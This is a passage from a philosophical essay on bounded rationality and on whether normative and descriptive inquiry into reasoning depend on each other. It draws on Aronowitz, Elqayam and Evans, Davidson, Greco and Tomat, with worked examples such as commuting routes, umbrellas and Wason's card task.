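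She also has a much easier remedy. She could go through all 25 memories once and then always take the route that came out ahead. This would be worth £1.93 the first evening and £6.93 on each later one, so by the fourth evening she would be better off in total than if she had kept guessing. Guessing may therefore be optimal on a single evening even though guessing every evening is not. Lieder and Griffiths advise judging a procedure by its average results, which favours judging the habit rather than the single guess.

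The weakness of this approach is that the theorist has to decide which drawbacks of thinking count. If the driver's dislike of thinking counts, her guesses become more rational the more she dislikes it.

**Effort within the agent's control.** We could avoid that result by holding fixed only what she could not have changed by trying harder. This fits the earlier case of someone who divides restaurant bills wrongly because he doesn't try. But it suits judgements of blame better than judgements of rationality. People cannot usually change their beliefs just by trying, and someone who overrates his own driving may have sincerely tried to be fair, in which case his opinion of himself would be rational by this test.

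How to judge the driver depends on the purpose of the judgment. The nursery manager, deciding whether to waive the fee, may care only about whether the driver tried to be on time. A friend who wants to give the driver useful advice should take her speed and memory as given, but not her habits. The designer of a navigation app need not take even her memory as given, because a phone can remember things for her. Lieder and Griffiths note that a strategy for people who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four, so an adviser needs to know the particular person's limits.

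If the verdict depends on the purpose, Carr is right about context, but the purpose only determines which question we are asking. Once we have specified the driver's speed, her memory and the fee, one memory is better than three by about 6p, whoever is asking and whatever the local conventions are. However, we can no longer call her rational without saying what we are holding fixed.

When we have no particular purpose in judging the driver, the best guide is probably how hard it would be for her to change each of her limits, not counting mere reluctance as a difficulty. Only limits she could not change in the time she has count as fixed. By that test, she was right to guess if this was her only trip, but if she drives home this way every evening, she should have worked out the quicker route long ago.

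## Whether normative and descriptive inquiry can do without the mixture

Assessing a real person, such as the driver, requires both norms and facts. Aronowitz goes further, suggesting that even people who want only one of them may need the other. If she is right, philosophers may need to observe how people think in order to work out what perfect rationality is, and psychologists may need a theory of how people ought to think before they can describe how people actually do.

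### Ranking people who fall short

Suppose philosophers could derive a complete theory of the ideal agent without observing anyone. Aronowitz argues that they still might not know which of two imperfect agents comes closer to the ideal, because closeness can depend on the environment.

Suppose a woman and a man both have the walker's original utilities: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella and 0 for a soaking. The woman always carries an umbrella, so she gets 5 wherever she lives. The man never carries one, so he averages 4 in a town where it rains on 60 per cent of days and 8 in a town where it rains on 20 per cent. An ideal agent who knew only how often it rains would carry an umbrella in the wet town but not in the dry one. The woman therefore falls short of the ideal agent only in the dry town, by 3, and the man only in the wet town, by 1, so whose habit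 is better depends on where they live.

But the same ideal, maximising expected utility, applies in both towns. The rainfall affects only which actions meet that ideal and how far each person falls short of it. Similarly, the rule "drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see" is the same in fog and in sunshine.

The facts alone do not settle the ranking either. If both people might end up in either town, the man's habit is better on average unless the wet town gets more than three-quarters of the weight. Aronowitz mentions a standard that gives more weight to success in the actual world and similar worlds than to success in an equally large range of remote possibilities. We can observe which environments resemble ours, but observation cannot establish that success in those environments ought to count for more.

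Some rankings need no such facts. De Bona and Staffel proved that someone who moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences becomes more accurate whatever the truth is. When a ranking does need facts, they may have nothing to do with psychology, as in the example of the two towns, where they come from rain gauges.

Psychology becomes essential when we want to give advice. In *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, Karlan considers what to tell someone with limited attention and memory who asks how she should reason. It seems odd to tell her to follow the ideal rules as closely as she can if she would predictably learn less by trying than by using a shortcut. Karlan also considers the reply that a shortcut may give the right answer for the wrong reasons. A beginner can win a fighting game by pressing buttons at random, but nobody thinks that is how to win tournaments. The reply is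 fair as a point about mastery, but a beginner who has to play tonight and has no time to practise should probably still press buttons at random.

The argument therefore shows that people who grade or advise limited agents usually depend on observation, but it does not show the same for a philosopher who only wants to say what the ideal is.

### Discovering a norm and justifying it

Aronowitz also suggests that we may need observation to understand the ideal itself. Philosophers might, for example, overlook some good ways of thinking if they never saw anyone use them.

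The psychologists Elqayam and Evans oppose the mixture in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”* (2011). In his reply, the philosopher Igor Douven imagines someone who learns that a football match will be cancelled if it continues to rain. Should this change her confidence that it will continue to rain? Douven thinks people have clear intuitions about such cases, but philosophers have not found the rule behind them.

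Learning what the referee will do if it rains is surely no reason to expect better weather, but an obvious rule for updating on the news would lower her credence in rain. Under this rule, she excludes the possibility that the rain continues and the match goes ahead, then updates in the usual Bayesian way. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in continued rain and thinks that rain would give the match an even chance of being cancelled. The excluded possibility has a probability of 0.25, which leaves 0.25 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, so her credence in rain falls to 0.25/0.75, or one-third.

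In other cases the credence should change. If she sees her neighbour carrying new skis and then learns that he would go skiing if he got a bonus, she should become more confident that he got one. Douven proposes studying how people update on such information, because the pattern might suggest a rule that philosophers have missed.

This would help with discovery, but we would still have to justify the rule. If 90 per cent of people became less confident of rain after hearing about the match, we would still conclude that they had made a mistake. To justify a rule, we would have to show something else, such as that people who follow it have more accurate credences.

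One could object that justification also relies on how people think. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by checking them against each other. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. In 1981 L. J. Cohen concluded that a psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason must match the correct normative theory, because theorists build both from the inferences people accept. People could still make slips, but their underlying ability would be faultless.

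Buckwalter and Stich, replying to the same article, say the main difficulty with this view is that almost any set of rules could be in reflective equilibrium for somebody. A gambler might believe that black is due after a run of red, bet accordingly and see no reason to change either the rule or the bets. His rule and his judgements agree, but he is wrong because a run of red doesn't make black more likely. They add that people may have two systems of reasoning, one of which they learn partly from their culture, so there may be no single underlying ability for the norms to match.

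Another commentator, Nickerson, asks where logic could get its authority if not from people finding it compelling. But using our judgement to recognise a good argument doesn't make the argument good, just as using our eyes to read a thermometer doesn't determine the temperature. Observing people is useful for finding norms, and their considered judgements are some evidence for a norm, but neither point shows that a norm is correct because people follow it.

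### Whether actual thinkers define the ideal

A stronger possibility is that the ideal thinker is an idealisation of actual thinkers, much as physicists' ideal gas is of real gases. In that case we could not define the ideal without studying actual thinkers, and a different starting point might lead to a different ideal. Aronowitz cites Hilary Kornblith's *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) for a view of this kind. Kornblith thinks philosophers should investigate knowledge itself, as chemists investigate gold, instead of analysing our concept of it. Biologists already appeal to animals' knowledge to explain how they survive, and Kornblith takes this knowledge to be true belief produced by a reliable process.

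If Kornblith is right, the study of the ideal depends on observation. But at least one part of the standard ideal, probabilistic coherence, does not seem to depend on it. The woman with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 about her parcel loses 0.2 to the bookmaker because of arithmetic, and she would lose it even if everyone else's credences also added up to 1.2. The argument does not rely on facts about human memory or reasoning.

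Kornblith could answer that the loss matters only to creatures with desires. He bases the authority of epistemic norms on desires because, whatever we want, we need reliable beliefs to get it. This is plausible, but nearly all agents want something, so the norms would depend on there being agents with desires, not on the details that psychologists discover. Aronowitz presents Kornblith's view as one possibility, and the argument establishes dependence only for someone who already accepts that view.

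### Ascribing beliefs and desires

Psychologists may in turn depend on norms, because they describe people as believing and wanting things. Aronowitz imagines a world in which we study human beings only as we now study volcanoes, and suggests that such a world might have no psychology.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for this dependence. Suppose a visitor hears a woman say "piove" whenever it rains. The word seems to mean "it is raining", but it could mean "it is sunny" if she is always wrong about the weather. The visitor cannot tell what she means without knowing what she believes, and often cannot find out what she believes without understanding her words. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to interpret people as mostly right and mostly consistent.

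Daniel Dennett similarly thought that we predict people, animals and even chess computers by working out what they ought to believe and do, given their situation and goals. On his view, anything whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs. Allan Gibbard, in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), argues that the concept of meaning is itself normative. If a woman means dog by "dog", for example, she ought not to call something a dog while denying that it is an animal.

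Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences supports part of this argument. An observer has to add assumptions, but need not assume that the person is rational. Stephen Stich, in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), argues that we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. On his account, when we say that someone believes it will rain, we mean roughly that she is in a state like the one that would lead us to say "It will rain."

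The gambler who bets on black after five reds in a row is a good test of these views. We understand immediately that he thinks black is due, because most of us have felt the same temptation. If we had to make him as rational as possible, we might instead say he has evidence that the wheel favours black. A flawless reasoner with unfamiliar concepts and interests might be much harder to understand. This suggests that similarity to us often matters more than rationality, although the two usually lead to the same interpretation because we are fairly rational ourselves.

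Comparing a creature with ourselves works less well when it is unlike us. We have little idea how a honeybee feels about two flowers, so we interpret its choices by assuming that it is seeking nectar. This means assuming that the bee has a goal and some ability to pursue it, but we need not assume that it has coherent credences.

Christopher Cherniak makes a similar point about people in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He argues that someone with beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things those beliefs and desires make appropriate. Suppose we think a woman believes it is raining, wants to stay dry and knows she is holding an umbrella. If she stands in the rain without opening it, and nothing else she does reflects these attitudes, we should doubt that she has them. But we would not doubt that she understands arithmetic just because she fails to notice that every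 natural number is the sum of four squares.

Cherniak's condition is still partly normative, since it includes the word "appropriate". A distinction in the commentary by Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning helps explain what kind of norm this might be. *Constitutive* norms make an activity what it is, while *regulative* norms guide it. Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but someone who ignores the traffic laws is still driving. If some minimal consistency is constitutive of having beliefs, a psychologist has to know what it requires in order to recognise a belief. She does not have to think that people ought to be consistent, just as someone can record a chess game without thinking that anyone ought to play chess.

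Psychology therefore probably depends on some assumption about how beliefs, desires and actions fit together. But this assumption is far weaker than decision theory, and most of the mistakes that psychologists study are compatible with it. The argument does not show that psychologists need a theory of the ideal agent, or that people must be rational.

### Inferring "ought" from "is"

Elqayam and Evans think psychologists would do better to stop judging how people think. Their main objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that purely factual premises do not support a conclusion about what ought to be the case. In their example, someone argues that people have a natural fear of heights and therefore should not fly. The argument needs a further premise, such as the claim that we ought to act on our natural fears, and there is little reason to believe that premise.

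They think psychologists make this mistake when several norms apply to the same task. Evidence can decide between two descriptions of what people do, but it cannot in the same way decide which of two norms is correct. In Wason's card puzzle, logic recommends turning over the A and the 7, while Chater and Oaksford's norm of reducing uncertainty favours the A and the 2. Elqayam and Evans reconstruct an argument from Oaksford and Chater's work as follows:

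1. People behave in a way that approximates Bayesian probability.
2. This behaviour is successful.
3. Therefore, Bayesian probability is the right norm.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich once used the same puzzle to argue for a different norm. He noticed that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the logical answer. He thought that people who understand a problem better tend to accept the right principle for it, so he took this as evidence that logic was the right norm. According to Elqayam and Evans, these participants made up only about 10 to 20 per cent of those tested, whereas Oaksford and Chater wanted to explain what the majority did. (Stanovich later gave up this way of choosing norms.)

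We need a view about whose answers are better before we can decide whether to follow the majority or the most able, and we cannot get that view from the data. This is a strong objection to choosing norms by their fit with behaviour.

In their reply to the article, Oaksford and Chater deny ever arguing this way and say that Bayesian norms get their authority from arguments such as the Dutch book, not from experiments. In Anderson's six steps, the norm enters only when the theorist derives the optimum. Once she has specified the goal, the environment and the limits, which answer is best is a matter of fact, like which route through a set of towns is shortest. The experiments then test whether she was right about people's goals and circumstances. Hahn agrees that a good fit makes behaviour intelligible but does not justify the norm.

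This is a good defence of rational analysis as a way of explaining behaviour, but it doesn't show that participants who chose the A and the 2 were right to do so. Even if they were trying to reduce their uncertainty efficiently, the experimenter had asked them which cards would test the rule, so arguably they should have aimed for certainty.

A valid argument for their choice would need a premise about the goal. Schurz describes the general form of such an argument, which combines a norm we already accept with a fact about the best way to satisfy it. Here, the argument would be that people ought to learn as much as they can about the rule from each card, that the A and the 2 are the most informative cards, and that people therefore ought to choose those two. Psychologists and statisticians can help to establish the second premise, but the first needs a separate defence.

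Elqayam and Evans can accept most of this, because they object only to what they call the *evaluative* "ought", as in "Poverty should not exist". They allow the *directive* "ought", as in "You must take the second exit", which tells a driver how to get where she wants to go. Schurz replies that a directive still gets its value from its goal. He seems right, but a psychologist can report that the second exit leads to the station without deciding whether anyone should go there.

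### Whether norms distort research

Elqayam and Evans also argue that norms have had a bad influence on what psychologists study and how they report it. One of their examples is the common practice of scoring inferences as correct or incorrect. Take the statement "If it snows, the path will be icy". Two inferences from it are valid:

- It is snowing, so the path is icy.
- The path is not icy, so it is not snowing.

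Two others are invalid:

- The path is icy, so it is snowing.
- It is not snowing, so the path is not icy.

Suppose one child accepts all four inferences and another rejects all four. Each gets two out of four, because the first child is right about the valid inferences and the second is right about the invalid ones. A psychologist who reported only the scores would miss that the children disagreed about every inference.

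The same habit can lead psychologists to misidentify the process behind an answer. Many distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and some treat a correct answer as a sign of slow thinking. But a gambler can reason slowly and carefully from the false "law of averages" to a wrong answer, and an experienced nurse can correctly recognise an illness at a glance. Elqayam and Evans call this mistake inferring "is" from "ought".

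They add that psychologists have neglected problems without an agreed answer. In one kind of puzzle, every inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth, and one of them says, "I am a liar, and snow is black." Most participants say they cannot tell whether the speaker is a liar. There are many systems of logic for paradoxical statements like this one and no standard way to choose between them, so psychologists cannot determine which answers are errors.

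These problems are real, but they do not all come from evaluating people. Fuller and Samuels point out that a psychologist with no opinion about whether people ought to be coherent could make the same mistake about slow thinking. If she wrongly assumed that slow thinking follows the probability axioms, she would still infer from a coherent answer that the person had thought slowly. Douven adds that once researchers have identified a bias, they can try to avoid it without abandoning norms altogether.

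Norms have also led to discoveries. McNair and Feeney discuss *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They doubt that psychologists would have studied it so much without a Bayesian norm to compare people with. The research taught psychologists a lot about how people represent statistics, including that people do better when a problem's description makes clear which groups are subsets of others.

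Girotto describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people heard a list of 19 men and 20 women and judged that it contained more men. The mistake helped to show that people estimate frequencies by how easily examples come to mind. A psychologist can call this answer false without saying how people ought to think, because the correct count is a fact about the list. Comparing answers with a standard can therefore be useful even when the psychologist does not endorse the standard as a norm.

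Elqayam and Evans accept this use of formal theories and take linguistics as their model. A linguist who studies African American Vernacular English includes double negation among its rules, even though a schoolteacher may object to "I don't know nothing". The linguist can describe those rules precisely without recommending or condemning them.

Cohen used the same comparison with linguistics to support the opposite conclusion, that people's underlying ability determines the norms of reasoning. But while double negation is correct in a dialect if all its speakers use it, the belief that black is due is mistaken even if every gambler in a casino holds it. The comparison therefore supports describing how people reason separately from judging it, but not treating the description as the standard.

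In their published response, Elqayam and Evans explained that they objected to standards that researchers treat as unconditional. They called the milder view held by many commentators, that some evaluation is acceptable alongside descriptive research, "soft normativism". They still recommended a purely descriptive psychology of reasoning, though they had always made an exception for applied work. For instance, therapists have successfully treated problem gamblers by teaching them about probability, and a therapist has to think that gambling less would be better for the patient.

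The evidence of harm supports recording what people did separately from how it compares with a standard, but it does not support banning the comparison. A psychologist who reported each child's four answers as well as the score would avoid the problem in the snow example.

### Models for different purposes

The philosopher Daniel Greco has a more relaxed attitude to idealisation. Thorstad, reviewing Greco's 2023 book *Idealization in epistemology* under the same title, describes his approach as "modest" modelling. A modest modeller uses a patchwork of partial models, as economists do, and relies on good judgement to choose between them, whereas an ambitious modeller wants one accurate theory of a whole subject. All models are idealised, so a critic has to offer a better model, not just point out that the existing one leaves something out.

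According to Karlan, Greco thinks that many models in epistemology have both normative and descriptive parts, which are harder to separate than they look. For example, a model of an agent with coherent credences might help predict what a doctor will do and also help the doctor decide. This makes the mixture seem ordinary, but it also weakens the case for approximate rationality as Aronowitz defines it, because she expects the combination to produce a single theory in some sense, and a modest modeller may not.

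The difficulty comes when Greco denies that there is always a fact behind the models. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The usual explanation is that Lewis had inconsistent beliefs stored in separate "fragments" of his mind. Greco instead models Lewis as having one consistent set of beliefs to explain how he used the street, and another to explain how he used the railway. Greco also says that modelling people as coherent is an idealisation, but that this does not imply they are incoherent.

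Thorstad objects that this seems to deny some of the most important discoveries about human thinking. It also creates a problem for the norm, because it is unclear how we could criticise Lewis for inconsistency if there were no fact about whether he was inconsistent. This seems right. A railway map with straight lines helps passengers plan their journeys, but it is not evidence that the tracks are straight or a reason to straighten them. Greco's approach shows that one idealised model can be useful for both description and advice, but not that the two depend on each other. We still have to know whether we are using the model to describe or to advise.

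Modest modellers should also let the evidence affect which models they choose. Greco argues that models with credences can do everything that models with all-or-nothing beliefs can do. Thorstad thinks this is premature, and mentions research on how people monitor their own thinking as an area where Bayesian models have done badly. People monitor their own memories differently from other people's, apparently because they rely on feelings that accompany their own remembering. A theorist who had already decided to describe everything with credences could easily overlook this.

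### A concept with both parts

Tomat (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between the Normative and the Descriptive*, proposes a concept that combines normative and descriptive inquiry from the start. *Bounded epistemic rationality* means inquiring in a way that leads to good enough accuracy, understanding or prediction, given the limits of a person's mind, time and surroundings. Psychologists help establish what we can expect of people. Someone who lives among unreliable sources and cannot tell which to trust, for instance, may hold false beliefs without being irrational.

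*Cilji omejene epistemske racionalnosti* (Tomat 2024), a second paper on the goals of this kind of rationality, adds that inquiry should concern questions relevant to the person inquiring. Someone who counted the bricks in a pavement might gain many new true beliefs without learning anything relevant to her.

Tomat hopes the concept will narrow the gap between "is" and "ought", partly through the principle that "ought" implies "can". But this principle can only excuse people from duties. If a patient cannot read every study of a drug before she has to decide whether to take it, the principle does not determine how many she ought to read.

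Suppose researchers find that people like her judge a drug's safety correctly 80 per cent of the time after an hour's reading and 85 per cent after a day's. This shows what she can achieve, but whether 80 per cent is good enough depends on how bad a mistake would be and what else she could do with the day. An hour is probably plenty for a cream that might cause a mild rash, but the extra time could easily be worth it for a drug that might damage her heart.

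Tomat accepts that deciding what is good enough remains a philosophical question. The concept therefore has two distinguishable parts, like the concept of a safe speed, which combines facts about braking distances with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can measure braking distances and philosophers can discuss acceptable risk independently, but setting a speed limit requires both.
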